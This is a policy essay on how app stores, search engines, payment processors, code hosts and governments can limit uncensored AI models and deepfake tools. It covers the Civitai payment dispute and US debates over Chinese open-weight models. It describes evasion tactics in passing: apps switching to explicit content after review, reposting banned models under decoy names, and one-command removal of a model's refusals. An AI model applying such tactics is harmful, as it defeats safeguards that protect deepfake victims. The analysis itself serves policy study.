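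Servers also make it easier to deceive app store reviewers. In November, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quoted a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching. After each download, the operator's server received details from the app, such as the user's language and where the user had come from, and used them to determine whether to show the explicit version. One apparent trigger was arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms, which a reviewer at Apple or Google would be unlikely to do.

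The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens a week. Apple removed 19 of them after the investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Apple had tightened its rules weeks before. Tsai was unimpressed by the new rules because the earlier ones already banned such apps, and argued that app review cannot defend against a developer who changes an app's behaviour after approval.

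### Store rules and apps that run local models

A phone runtime such as PocketPal creates a similar problem without any deception. Apple's reviewers can test the app with one or two models, but a user can later load a different one. That can completely change what the app will write or draw, even though its code and stated purpose stay the same.

Several rules in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* could apply to such an app, but none fits it well. Rule 1.1.4 forbids overtly sexual or pornographic material. A runtime need not contain any, since the material appears only after the user loads a model and asks for it. Rule 1.2 requires apps with user-generated content to filter what people post, respond to reports and block abusive users, but someone chatting with an offline model doesn't post anything or interact with other users.

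Rule 2.3.1 bans hidden features, but developers usually advertise a runtime's ability to load other models. Apple also restricts apps that download new code, but weights are numbers read by code already in the app. Rule 4.7 may be the closest fit. It lets apps offer some software that isn't built in, including chatbots, and makes developers responsible for making sure it follows Apple's rules. If Apple treated a downloadable model as a chatbot, PocketPal's maker would be responsible for every model in the app's catalogue. It would be harder to hold the maker responsible for a file that the user imported from elsewhere.

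In October 2026 Apple extended App Store rule 1.2 to cover intimate images made without consent, including those made with AI. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that apps must actively prevent and remove such images. Rijo (2026) explains in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* that developers who do not fix a violation after Apple notifies them risk having their apps removed. A new rule, 2.5.19, covers apps that hide their real purpose during review, and a developer who breaks it can also lose their Apple developer account.

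The change to rule 1.2 could matter a great deal for apps that run image models on the phone. Their developers cannot see the images users generate, so they cannot remove prohibited ones afterwards. They would need to build in a filter or accept only models that refuse to make such images. Apple could therefore use its store to require the kind of default filter that few developers on Hugging Face Spaces chose to add. The rule matters much less for text models, which account for most of PocketPal's use.

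Google Play forbids sexual content and apps that degrade or objectify people, including those that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", but developers of general-purpose runtimes make no such claim. Since 2024 Google has also required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output in the app. A runtime's developer can comply by adding a report button, but the button doesn't prevent output that the user wanted.

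None of the apps described in the January and April audits is a general-purpose runtime, so the removals don't show a store punishing an app for the models it can load. If Apple or Google objected to such a runtime, the easiest compromise would be to drop uncensored models from its built-in catalogue but keep the import function. That would stop users who pick models from the list, but someone who had read about a particular model on r/LocalLLaMA could still download the file in a browser and import it.

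### Getting an app from outside the store

iPhone owners have some ways around a rejection. In the European Union, developers can distribute apps through other marketplaces or their own websites, and in Japan they can use other marketplaces. Apple still checks these apps, but against fewer rules. The April 2026 version of the guidelines applies the ban on hidden features to them, but not the ban on pornography or the main requirements for user-generated content. A runtime that Apple had rejected over sexual output could therefore still reach iPhones in those places.

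In other countries, an iPhone owner can install an app with Xcode, Apple's free programming tool. PocketPal's code is public, so anyone with a Mac and some patience can install it this way, but with a free account they have to renew the app every seven days. Most people would not put up with that, though a determined user would.

Android has always let people install apps from websites. In August 2025, Google announced that certified Android phones would accept apps only from developers who had verified their identity, including apps from outside Google Play. The rule would take effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and in other countries from 2027. On that schedule, most Android owners could still install an anonymous developer's app at the end of 2026. After complaints, Google also promised a way for experienced users to install apps from unverified developers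 if they accepted the risk.

Developer verification establishes who made an app but doesn't assess which models it can load. PocketPal's developer could verify their identity and continue as before. But Google could then block a developer's apps on most Android phones, and a court could name the developer in an order. An anonymous programmer who published a version of PocketPal with a filter removed would lose more than the original's developer. Verification may do less against commercial nudify apps, whose operators already open accounts with the stores. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that journalists traced the network of disguised apps to a company in Hong Kong.

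A phone owner can also avoid installing a runtime. LM Studio can let other devices on the same network use a model on a home computer, so the phone may need only a browser or an ordinary chat app. Hosted services such as Venice.ai also work in a browser. In its guidelines, Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet".

Computers are much more open. Microsoft and Apple run app stores for Windows and macOS, but people can get Ollama and LM Studio from their makers' websites. Both operating systems warn about programs from unknown developers, but the computer's owner can usually override a warning. Apple also scans many Mac programs for malware before their developers release them. Linux users can install llama.cpp from a distribution such as Debian or build it from the source code. Some Windows laptops come in a restricted mode that accepts only apps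 from Microsoft's store, but the owner can turn this off for free.

Apple or Microsoft could in principle make uncensored models harder to run by making computers as restrictive as iPhones. But that would place a heavy burden on every programmer, business and game maker that distributes its own software.

### The attorneys general's letter to search engines

People often use search engines to find software on the open web. On 22 August 2025, State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about sexual deepfakes made without consent. They asked the companies to describe how they restricted or demoted such images and the tools for making them, and to commit to doing more. A coalition of 47 attorneys general sent similar letters to payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, according to the National Association of Attorneys General release *State and Territory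 Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025). Payment Expert (2025) reported that these letters asked the companies to explain their controls and do more to stop sellers from making money from the images.

The attorneys general compared searches for deepfake tools with searches for dangerous information. Results for "how to build a bomb" were mostly government pages, encyclopedias and responsible scientific articles, and results for "how to kill yourself" listed crisis lines first. But searches for "undress apps" or "nudify apps" returned the tools and lists of the best ones, without a warning. Google also showed paid results for "undress apps" in 2024, according to 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*.

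In their letter, the attorneys general set no deadline, threatened no penalty and did not accuse the companies of breaking a particular law. They also stressed their respect for the companies' free-speech rights. The companies could therefore answer in general terms. The San Francisco letters to Apple and Google named particular apps, which made it easier to tell whether the companies had acted.

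Search engines had already done more to limit deepfake nudes than to limit the tools that make them. The attorneys general acknowledged this work, citing a Google help page and a report that Microsoft would help people remove such images from Bing's image search. Google said in July 2024 that ranking changes had reduced exposure to explicit images in searches for such fakes by more than 70%. Victims can report a picture so that a search engine can look for duplicates, but they don't report the tools' websites, many of which also offer harmless functions.

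Uncensored models would be even harder for a search engine to handle. The page for a nudify app usually has one main purpose, while an uncensored model has both lawful and harmful uses. A search engine could change the results only for searches that state a harmful purpose, such as undressing a classmate. This would spare most lawful users but miss anyone who searched for the model by name.

### Whom a missing search result stops

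The app stores are a partial test of search restrictions. In April, Apple told 9to5Mac that it had already blocked many of the search terms in the Tech Transparency Project's report and had since blocked more. By the October audit, both stores blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple also blocked "AI NSFW". Every test account could still download dozens of nudify apps, which appeared in searches for blander terms.

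The researchers had a list of other search terms ready, but a real 13-year-old who got no results for "nudify" might have given up. Their test shows that the apps were still easy to reach, but not how many people reached them. AppMagic's daily download estimates could help measure that. If downloads of these apps fell just after Apple blocked the terms, the size of the fall would roughly indicate how many people had relied on those terms to find them.

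Commercial operators can also reach customers through advertising. The network that WIRED investigated bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that led straight to its apps, so users didn't have to search for them. The makers of free uncensored models have no sales to fund advertising, but enthusiasts recommend their models on r/LocalLLaMA and in chat groups, and links posted there work even if Google has removed the page from its results.

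Someone who has a runtime hardly needs a search engine, because the runtime can download models by name and people share those names in forums and chat groups. Search engines could also hide the runtimes, but that would make it harder for anyone to run an ordinary model.

Losing a search result therefore mostly affects newcomers who know what they want to do but not which program or model they need. Suppose 30% of newcomers rely on a search engine and 70% of those find another route when the result disappears. Use among newcomers then falls by 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If half of all potential users already have a working copy, use across the whole group falls by 4.5%. The 30% is only an illustration, and the figure for nudify websites would not establish the real share, because people who want a one-click tool probably search differently from people willing to install a runtime.

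A small reduction could still be worthwhile if it affected the right people. A teenager who impulsively searches for a way to make a fake nude of a classmate may lose interest after one useless page of results, and a warning about the law might help. That teenager is also the person least likely to install llama.cpp, so the attorneys general's proposal is much more promising for websites and apps that make these images on request than for models that run offline.

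## What happened when payment processors cut off Civitai

Civitai lets people download image models for free, but it sells memberships and Buzz, a currency for generating images on the site without a graphics card of one's own. Payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for online sellers, could therefore pressure Civitai in a way they could not pressure someone who only gives files away.

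Many of the free models were made to imitate real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted nearly 35,000 models for making pictures of identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. The great majority were on Civitai. Such models are often LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a larger image model to draw one person.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

The dispute began months before most users heard of it. Civitai (2025) wrote in October 2025 that payment processors had given it an ultimatum that January: remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. By its account, better moderation would not have been enough. Civitai had an interest in making the demand look unreasonable.

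Civitai first tried narrower rules in April, when it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site also banned hypnosis and pictures of guns pointed at people. It let models of real people stay, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them.

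The processor left despite Civitai's new rules. Civitai announced on 20 May, in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), that card payments would stop that Friday. They stopped a day early, on Thursday, 22 May, without warning. Users could no longer buy Buzz or start or renew a membership by card. Civitai had moved to a processor called Paddle in August 2024, as it announced in *Paddle* (2024), but it did not name the company that left in May. Some users asked why Civitai didn't go back to the old rules, since the new ones had failed. Civitai replied that specialist processors would not begin talks without the new rules.

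Also on 22 May, Civitai banned every model and image of a real person, sexual or not, including fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) said the company had to finish the change that week to keep talking to specialist payment partners. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without consent, so it doesn't explain a ban on non-sexual images. The payment partners' demand better explains both the breadth of the ban and the hurry.

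### Two sites with the same files

Civitai expected to accept cryptocurrency within days, bank transfers from American customers a week later, and cards again in June. Card payments returned in October, through the processor Stripe, but only on Civitai Green, a separate site for non-sexual content. The main site kept its sexual content and relied on gift cards and experiments with cryptocurrency.

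Civitai also had to change its main site so that the other site could accept card payments. Users earn some Buzz for free by taking part in the community, but they could no longer spend it on sexual images. Civitai called this restriction essential for adding card payments safely.

In April 2026, Civitai restricted civitai.com to non-sexual content and moved mature content to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says on its sales page *The creator-first Civitai alternative* that the mature site accepts only cryptocurrency.

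Both sites were still running in late November 2026, and Civitai was adding features to them every week. The split makes little difference to offline use, as one update in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) shows. Since early November, a model's maker has been able to give it a different title, description and cover picture on each site, while the two listings share the same files. Civitai checks the civitai.com listing for mature content. A person who finds a model there under a harmless picture may therefore be downloading the same files that civitai.red lists under an explicit one, and the model will produce the same kinds of images on a home computer whichever site it came from.

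### How much business Civitai lost

The number of people buying Buzz fell 53% by Civitai's own count, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Losing card payments surely caused much of the drop.

But other things changed in those five months. Civitai banned a lot of popular content. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July, so Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from its image generator (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). Civitai had also urged customers in May to stock up on Buzz and buy a year's membership before card payments ended. Some of the customers who stopped buying may have been using what they had already paid for.

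Activity on the site seems to have fallen much less than purchases did. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an analysis posted on Civitai, found 12% fewer published generations in the first four days of July than in the same days of the previous four months. Four days is a very short period. The decline began around 8 May, two weeks before card payments stopped, so the new content rules may have contributed more to it than the loss of card payments.

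Neither figure measures what people do with models at home. Someone who stopped buying Buzz because their card no longer worked could download the same model for free and run it on their own machine, if they had a suitable one. That person would be both a lost customer for Civitai and a new offline user. The 53% therefore can't substitute for the reduction in use in the earlier estimate, and some of it may reflect users moving offline, the shift a regulator would least want.

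### Where the banned models went

Users began organising an archive on Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its content rules would have to change. The ban on real people sped up the archiving. Civitai briefly let the original uploaders access their files before deleting them, and users urged each other to save models while they could, according to Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Maiberg expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

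Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. They gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models, and by July 2025 a reporter there had used it to trace more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Roughly one in ten had reappeared on a single other hub within two months. Those models could have accounted for much more than a tenth of the use, because archivists presumably saved the popular ones first.

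The uploaders wanted other people to find the models without Hugging Face noticing them, so they gave the files names such as "Test model" and listed the real names in an index on a separate website. Visitors to that site could enter a deleted model's name, old address or fingerprint and get a link to the copy. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity found nothing. This made the models harder to reach for people who didn't know about the index, but added only one click for those who did. According to TechTactician, the index was still running after Civitai's split in April 2026.

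Hugging Face could have used the fingerprints too, since Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet included one for every deleted model. Civitai has since shown that a hub can check for copies routinely. In October 2026 it began refusing to publish files that were already live under another creator's name, according to Releasebot. Uploaders could defeat such a check by changing a single byte, but the index could then no longer match the altered file to the original's fingerprint, so somebody would have to enter the link by hand.

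Hugging Face did much less in practice. The models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer sent the company links to the models it had examined, some of which were explicitly for pornography, and Hugging Face removed some of the models. The others still online on 24 July included a video model whose description referred to a film that an actress had made at 15. Hugging Face also left the uploaders' accounts in place, although a few accounts seemed to have posted much of the material and one mentioned the archive project in its profile.

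Those accounts were a much better target than mradermacher, which also publishes copies of ordinary models. Deleting them would have inconvenienced few lawful users, though people might have used an occasional model for satire, such as the two of Vladimir Putin that 404 Media found. But the account owners had already saved the files once and could have reposted them elsewhere.

It is unclear how many of the 5,000 are still there. AI Forensics' 2026 investigation covered only Spaces, so it doesn't settle the matter.

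### The second site to give way

Many model makers moved from Civitai to Tensor.Art, a similar commercial site. In July 2025, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

The main advantage of payment pressure over a ban by a single hub is that competing commercial sites depend on the same small industry to process their payments. A user who leaves one site for another may therefore face the same rule a few weeks later. In the estimate, this lowers *d*, the share of people who find another route.

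Pressure from payment processors works only as long as the next site also needs card payments from the same sort of customer. Hugging Face gives the files away and sells mostly to developers and businesses. Neither 404 Media nor Transformer describes any payment company pressing it to remove the models. Most of the pressure that led Hugging Face to act came from reporters with lists of web addresses.

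### What a processor cannot take back

The nearly 35,000 models in *Deepfakes on Demand* had been downloaded an average of about 430 times each. Some of those downloads were repeats, and the popular models must account for most of them, but a typical celebrity's model was probably on many computers when Civitai deleted it. Anyone who had a copy could still run it with free software.

Civitai's ban should become more effective over time. A model made in 2024 cannot draw somebody who became famous in 2026, so somebody has to train a new one, which Civitai will no longer publish. People can still train LoRAs at home and share them, but fewer will probably do so without Civitai's audience. Newer image models also need newer LoRAs, so the archived ones gradually become less useful.

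Image editors have made these files less necessary, because an editor needs only one photograph to undress the person in it and no special model of that person. Few of the requests to AI Forensics' Spaces involved a recognisable public figure, which suggests that many people now want pictures of somebody they know, and a ban on celebrity models does very little for those victims.

### Lawful speech and the freedom to refuse risk

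Much of what Civitai removed was legal, such as images of adults hypnotised or wearing nappies, and some was harmless, such as a picture of Harrison Ford in a hat. Civitai complained that some payment companies treat sites with user-made sexual content as high-risk even if the content is lawful and moderated. If a legislature had passed the same rules, American courts would have examined them under the First Amendment, which doesn't bind private companies. Civitai's users also had neither of the safeguards that Zittrain wanted for government blocks. They never saw the processors' demands, and they could appeal only to Civitai, which had not wanted the rules.

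The rules also fit the harm badly, because Stripe sorted businesses by type rather than by consent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* described how, in 2023, Stripe refused to work with anyone in the adult industry while it processed payments for Civitai, where people shared models that imitated celebrities. Models on the site could put an unwilling woman into pornography, yet Stripe denied accounts to performers who had agreed to be filmed.

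Payment companies can reasonably reply that they don't have to do business with everyone, and that adult sites can bring more disputed charges, fraud and legal trouble than most. A processor that knowingly handled money for illegal images could share the blame. It also can't inspect thousands of models to find those that depict a real person, so refusing the whole category is much easier. And a refusal doesn't silence anyone completely, as civitai.red shows.

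The reply is strongest for models of real people, where the victims never consented and a hub has repeatedly failed to act. It is much weaker for invented characters. Civitai wrote in October 2025 that it had spent nine months approaching every high-risk processor that would listen, without success. When nearly all the companies in an industry refuse the same customer, their separate decisions have much the same effect as a law.

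### American policy on fair banking

In August 2025, President Trump took up a version of this complaint in an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. The order is aimed at banks and other financial companies that restrict customers because of their politics or religion, or because of lawful business that the company disfavours for political reasons. Sexual images of fictional adults are generally lawful in the United States, so the order might seem to cover Civitai.

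In practice the order offers it little help. A processor can say it left because of disputed charges or the risk of being sued, neither of which is a political reason. The order is also addressed mainly to federal regulators, and tells them to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a client will embarrass the bank. Regulators proposed rules to do this in October 2025. Ending that criticism removes one motive for banks to drop unpopular clients, but it doesn't oblige a processor to accept them, and the order gives a rejected client no new right to sue.

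In the same month as the order, however, state attorneys general asked payment companies to do more against sellers of deepfake tools. A processor that refuses Civitai's mature site therefore pleases the states and takes a small risk with the federal government. Sogni still described that site as crypto-only in mid-2026, so the order had evidently not restored card payments.

### Who gets paid for uncensored models

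Payment companies have power only where people sell something, and much of the offline ecosystem is free, including llama.cpp and the compressed copies of models that most home users run. The table shows which parts involve payment.

| What people pay for | Example | If card payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Images made on a company's servers | Civitai's Buzz, Sogni's subscriptions | Customers pay in cryptocurrency, move or give up |
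| Early or permanent access to a model | Paid models on Civitai | New sales fall, and buyers keep their files |
| A model made to order | Commissions on Civitai | Buyer and maker can arrange payment privately |
| Support for a maker's work | Donations through Ko-fi | The maker earns less, and old releases stay free |
| Runtimes and ordinary downloads | llama.cpp, Hugging Face | Nothing changes |

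Hosted services are the most exposed to payment processors' decisions, but processors don't treat them all alike. Sogni takes cards for access to more than 50 uncensored image and video models, from $20 a month. A customer whose card Civitai's mature site can't charge can use it to buy a very similar service from Sogni. Sogni also accepts cryptocurrency for the same catalogue at the same prices, so it could keep selling if its processor cut it off.

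Model makers on Civitai can charge a fee for each image that others generate with their model, sell access to a version, collect tips and, since November 2026, take commissions for custom work. The fee per image applies only on Civitai's servers, because nobody can count the images that people make at home. Early access lasts at most 30 days, so buyers are mostly paying to get a version sooner. Paid files leak easily, since one buyer can give a copy to everybody else.

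Civitai also pays model makers from a monthly pool, which it described in an earlier announcement as a portion of the previous month's revenue. When card payments stopped, it warned that June's pool would probably shrink. By cutting the revenue that funds this pool, a processor can discourage people from making models that it cannot delete.

How much losing income matters depends on why people make models. Some ask for donations. In *Announcement*, posted on Hugging Face, obsxrver invited people to support their work through Ko-fi, a donation site, and get access to new releases. Ko-fi relies on PayPal and Stripe, so processors could cut off these donations too. But most accounts that have published an uncensored text model have published only one, and Heretic made it possible to uncensor a model with a single command. People who do that once, for free, are unlikely to be motivated by money.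 Good image models take more effort because the maker has to collect pictures, train the model and test it, so a loss of income would probably reduce the supply of image models sooner than that of text models.

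## What hosting companies have removed and what governments ask of them

Free projects can do without card payments, but someone still has to host their code and files. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, is the main host for software and stores the code of llama.cpp, PocketPal and many other programs. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google rent out machines that can run a model. Smaller web infrastructure companies, such as domain registrars, keep commercial services reachable.

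### A suspension on GitHub

On 5 January 2023, GitHub suspended the account behind Automatic1111, the most used interface for running Stable Diffusion at home, and took the project offline. It soon restored both, according to PopTopic's *Stable Diffusion*. GitHub gave no official explanation at the time. Some users suspected Microsoft of protecting its own image model, and others blamed complaints from artists opposed to AI. PopTopic is a weak source, since it describes Stable Diffusion as a tool for compressing data, but the suspension itself is not in doubt.

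Automatic1111 works without an internet connection, so people who had installed it could keep making images. Many of them also had the source code, because the usual way to install the program is to copy the whole project from GitHub. Other users had forks under their own accounts. Someone could have continued development from any of these copies, but the original came back before anyone needed to, so the episode doesn't show how many users would have switched to a new version.

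A permanent removal would mostly have hurt the program's development. Tutorials link to the original address, and contributors send their changes there. A fork can take over, but people first have to agree on which one to trust, and a stranger could use the confusion to spread a copy containing malware. This would disrupt a fast-moving project like llama.cpp more than a finished program, but llama.cpp would also recover sooner than most, since Hugging Face employs its core team and could presumably host the code itself within days.

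### GitHub's rule on sexual deepfakes

In 2024 GitHub banned projects that are designed for, or encourage, making intimate images of people without their consent. The rule concerns a project's purpose, so GitHub can still host a face-swapping program, which can be useful to film editors, if its developers don't promote the abusive use. The developers of an abusive tool can therefore try to comply by rewriting its description without changing the code.

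The rule has not worked well. In January 2025, WIRED reported that more than a dozen programs used by makers of sexual deepfakes had escaped enforcement. Removing a program also doesn't delete the copies on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy can upload it again under a less conspicuous name, as the archivists of Civitai's banned models did with those models on Hugging Face.

GitHub could still find many of the worst projects. Garcia and colleagues identified about 410 explicitly malicious applications from public material that GitHub can also read, and one person could check them all in a few weeks. Deleting the confirmed ones would take ready-made tools away from unskilled users and inconvenience few people with legitimate uses, such as novelists or therapists. The uncensored models behind these applications would still run.

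### The day Anthropic switched off two models

A government can do far more about a model that stays on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

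No customer held a copy of either model, and no other company could supply one without Anthropic's cooperation. In the earlier estimate's terms, *h* and *d* were both 0 and *c* was 1, so use fell by 100%. But the directive did not cover most of the Americans who lost access. WorldCom had also chosen to cut off people an order did not cover when it complied with Pennsylvania's blocking order.

Sending the same letter to the developer of a published model would not affect existing copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For published weights, those would have to be companies other than the developer, such as the hub that distributes the file, the cloud company that runs it, or a business that builds a product on it.

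### Four American plans for Chinese models

The American debate about hosting is mostly about China, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In 2025 the Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). These measures would have relied on the same intermediaries, though they were not aimed at uncensored models in particular.

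The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List. Axios reports that this would have effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. But the list formally requires exporters to get a licence before they transfer controlled technology to a listed company, whereas someone who downloads published weights is receiving technology. The effect on downloads would therefore have depended heavily on the details and on how cautious the listing made company lawyers.

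The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered issuing an advisory about threats from Chinese labs. An advisory would not be binding. A bank's security team would still find it hard to ignore, but a hobbyist probably wouldn't read it.

The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No cloud company can honestly guarantee the security of a model someone else trained, so many would have dropped Chinese models or charged more for them. The order's effect would have depended heavily on how it defined "host". If hosting meant only running a model for customers, Hugging Face could have kept offering the files for download, and home users would not have noticed a change. If it included storing files, Hugging Face would have had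 to accept liability for every Chinese model or take them all down, perhaps along with the thousands of models others have built from them.

The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models. Such rules could in principle bind companies that use a model as well as those that host it.

Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four.

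### Why the plans came back and then stalled

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models in independent rankings. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it seemed certain the administration would list some Chinese companies.

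Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they opposed a prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

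Several signatories would have to carry out any restriction. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, Microsoft owns GitHub and a large cloud business, and Nvidia sells the hardware. They also earn money from open models, directly or indirectly. Amazon and Google, the other two cloud companies that MacCarthy expects a ban to reach, were not among the first signatories. Open models compete with Anthropic's own, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), he preferred controls on chips, action against distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

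The White House backed off the bans it was contemplating, at least for a time, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. At a meeting in August, it showed companies a voluntary framework under which the government can review advanced models for 30 days before release. It has not published the text. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they have been released (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). That wording does not rule out a review before release. Officials said at the same meeting that they might add open models later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

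By June, a US government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the designations had still not come by mid-October. In November the administration listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, the publisher of the Qwen models. The stated reason was the suspected diversion of AI chips to China (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*), and the listing didn't apply to Qwen itself.

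Also in November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. At the start of December 2026, the United States apparently had no general ban on hosting, downloading or using these models.

### Restrictions on what the government buys

The US defence act passed in December 2025 forbids the Pentagon to use or acquire AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and extends the ban to contractors, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers, for example for research. The statute names DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. It also covers successors to DeepSeek's models and AI from any company in which High Flyer holds at least 20%, according to the text in the ETO database of AI laws.

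Zhou describes two proposals in Congress for further restrictions, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models and from buying software built on them. The Senate's next defence bill names ten Chinese developers and covers "derivative models", including retrained, merged, distilled or compressed versions. A GGUF copy of a Qwen model would therefore count as Chinese, whoever made the copy.

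It would be hard to tell from a file whether the model in it is a derivative. The GGUF field for a model's parents is optional, and a distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights. The rule would work mainly because contractors have a lot to lose from giving the Pentagon a false assurance. A cautious contractor would ask its suppliers where their models came from and avoid suppliers that could not answer.

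Such a rule could affect many American companies. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 product on Kimi, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, so a contractor's programmers might have to stop using an American tool. Two House committees wrote to Cursor and Airbnb in April about their use of Chinese AI. Airbnb replied that it used a few Chinese open models, but only through approved American providers, so a rule for hosts would affect it indirectly.

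### British, European and Californian duties

Measures against the most capable models would miss the image models that people use for sexual abuse. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on technology policy, made this point in 2024 in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It noted that these image models have far fewer than 10 billion parameters, its threshold for the powerful models under review. Lawmakers have dealt with the image models separately, through laws about a tool's purpose.

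California's AB 621, in force since 1 January 2026, puts the clearest duty on hosts. It allows victims and public prosecutors to sue anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids, the making of sexual deepfakes without consent. The law presumes a company is in violation if it receives evidence that its services keep a "deepfake pornography service" running and does not stop providing them within 30 days. Prosecutors can seek up to $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice.

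The duty could fall on a web host, a cloud company, a payment processor or a domain registrar. It applies only if the customer's *primary purpose* is making sexual deepfakes, so it covers companies that serve a nudify website but not those that serve the maker of a general-purpose runtime. The 30 days give a host time to check the evidence, but also give the operator time to move. An operator who moves every month might avoid being cut off, but would lose customers and have to do a good deal of work.

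In May 2026, European Union negotiators agreed to amend the AI Act to ban systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The AI Act regulates those who put a system on the market or use one professionally, and leaves purely personal use to other laws. A host that only stores files falls mainly under the EU's Digital Services Act, which shields it from liability for illegal content until it knows about the content, then requires it to act quickly.

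The AI Forensics study found filters in very few of the Spaces it reviewed. When a visitor generates an image in a Space, Hugging Face runs the model on its own processors, which makes it harder to argue that the company is a passive host. Regulators would still have to decide whether Hugging Face or the person who uploaded the Space is the system's provider.

The British offence goes furthest because it applies to individuals who use these tools at home. The government introduced it in the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, and the maximum sentence is five years. It doesn't cover an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion, but it would cover a LoRA trained to produce such images. A host that knowingly kept offering such a file would risk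 prosecution as a supplier.

Police, like hubs, cannot see what is on an offline computer. They usually find out after seizing it for another reason. But the offence gives holders a reason to delete the file.

### Keeping a model out of business

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* warns that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. MacCarthy thinks a ban could work because it would reach Hugging Face and the cloud companies. Both views can be right, depending on the ban's purpose.

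If the aim is to stop American companies from depending on Chinese models, private copies hardly matter, and the government might not need a ban. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the actual approach was "slower and more durable", and pointed to procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

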